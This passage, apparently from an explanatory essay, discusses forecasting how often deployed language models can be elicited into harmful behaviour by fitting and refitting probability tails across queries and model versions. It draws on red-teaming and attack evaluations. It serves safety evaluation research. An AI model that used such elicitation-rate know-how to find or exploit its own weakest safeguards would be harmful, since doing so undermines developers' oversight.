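After release, the developer no longer has to guess what users will ask. Refitting the line as traffic grows, as Jones and colleagues propose, should therefore make forecasts less vulnerable to changes in the queries. In the worked example, it would also quickly reveal a wrong slope. Suppose the tail is really the steeper one, and the developer first releases the model to a small share of users. After a million queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability would be about 5.4%, compared with the original line's prediction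 of 2.1%, a gap several times the sampling error. The developer could then refit the line and forecast a billion queries from a million instead of from 1,000.

A developer who can measure the elicitation probability of only one query in 100 gets a sample of 10,000 from the million, and loses two of the three tenfold steps. The method also detects a problem only after users have started using the new version. It suits harms that a developer can tolerate in small numbers, such as bad advice about refunds. It is much less useful for harms where even one success may be unacceptable, such as instructions to make a poison gas.

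There is also little time to collect data on each model. OpenAI's study covers four successive models in about seven months, so each had roughly two months before the next replaced it. The process isn't stationary even within one version. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of the variation during a deployment probably comes from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

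### How far an old tail can stretch

Carrying an old estimate forward is most justified for common faults in a single family of models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 behaviours changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and assuming no change worked about as well overall as an elaborate simulation. A developer could keep the old tail and widen it by the changes observed between earlier versions. Some hydrologists recommend the same treatment for changes whose cause they cannot identify.

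It is hard to know how much to widen the estimate's range when the model changes. OpenAI's comparison contains 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates, but they come from only three version changes. If the next change is a random draw from the same process as those three, it has a one-in-four chance of being the largest so far. To set a limit that the next change has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the developer needs 19 past changes. At OpenAI's pace that would take nearly four years, and AISI's measurements suggest that the process itself would speed up in that time.

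When a behaviour is new, there is no tail from earlier models to widen. A query with an elicitation probability of zero has no finite score, so a million such queries provide no more data for fitting a tail than a hundred. AISI concluded from its supply chain tests that information about past incidents is valuable for assessing a new model, but that finding failures no earlier model showed remains an urgent and open technical question.

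Many new behaviours may look sudden only because testers count complete successes. If each step of an attack becomes a little more reliable, −ln p for the whole attack falls smoothly, and an analyst who recorded partial progress could see the first complete success coming. This explanation is plausible for The Last Ones, where AISI counts completed steps. It is less convincing for Zero Energy, where the successful models devised new techniques for problems they met on the way, so an analyst would have needed to know in advance which partial results were signs of progress.

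Researchers could test part of this disagreement by fitting a tail to one version, adjusting it by any of these methods, and comparing the forecast with the next version's worst queries in a pool of 100,000. Jones and colleagues used pools of that size, but there seems to be no published test of a tail forecast across versions. Until there is one, a developer can at least check whether any queries had measurable elicitation probabilities on the old version. If several did, there is a tail to adjust. If none did, the new version needs its own tests, including attempts to make it do what the old one could not.
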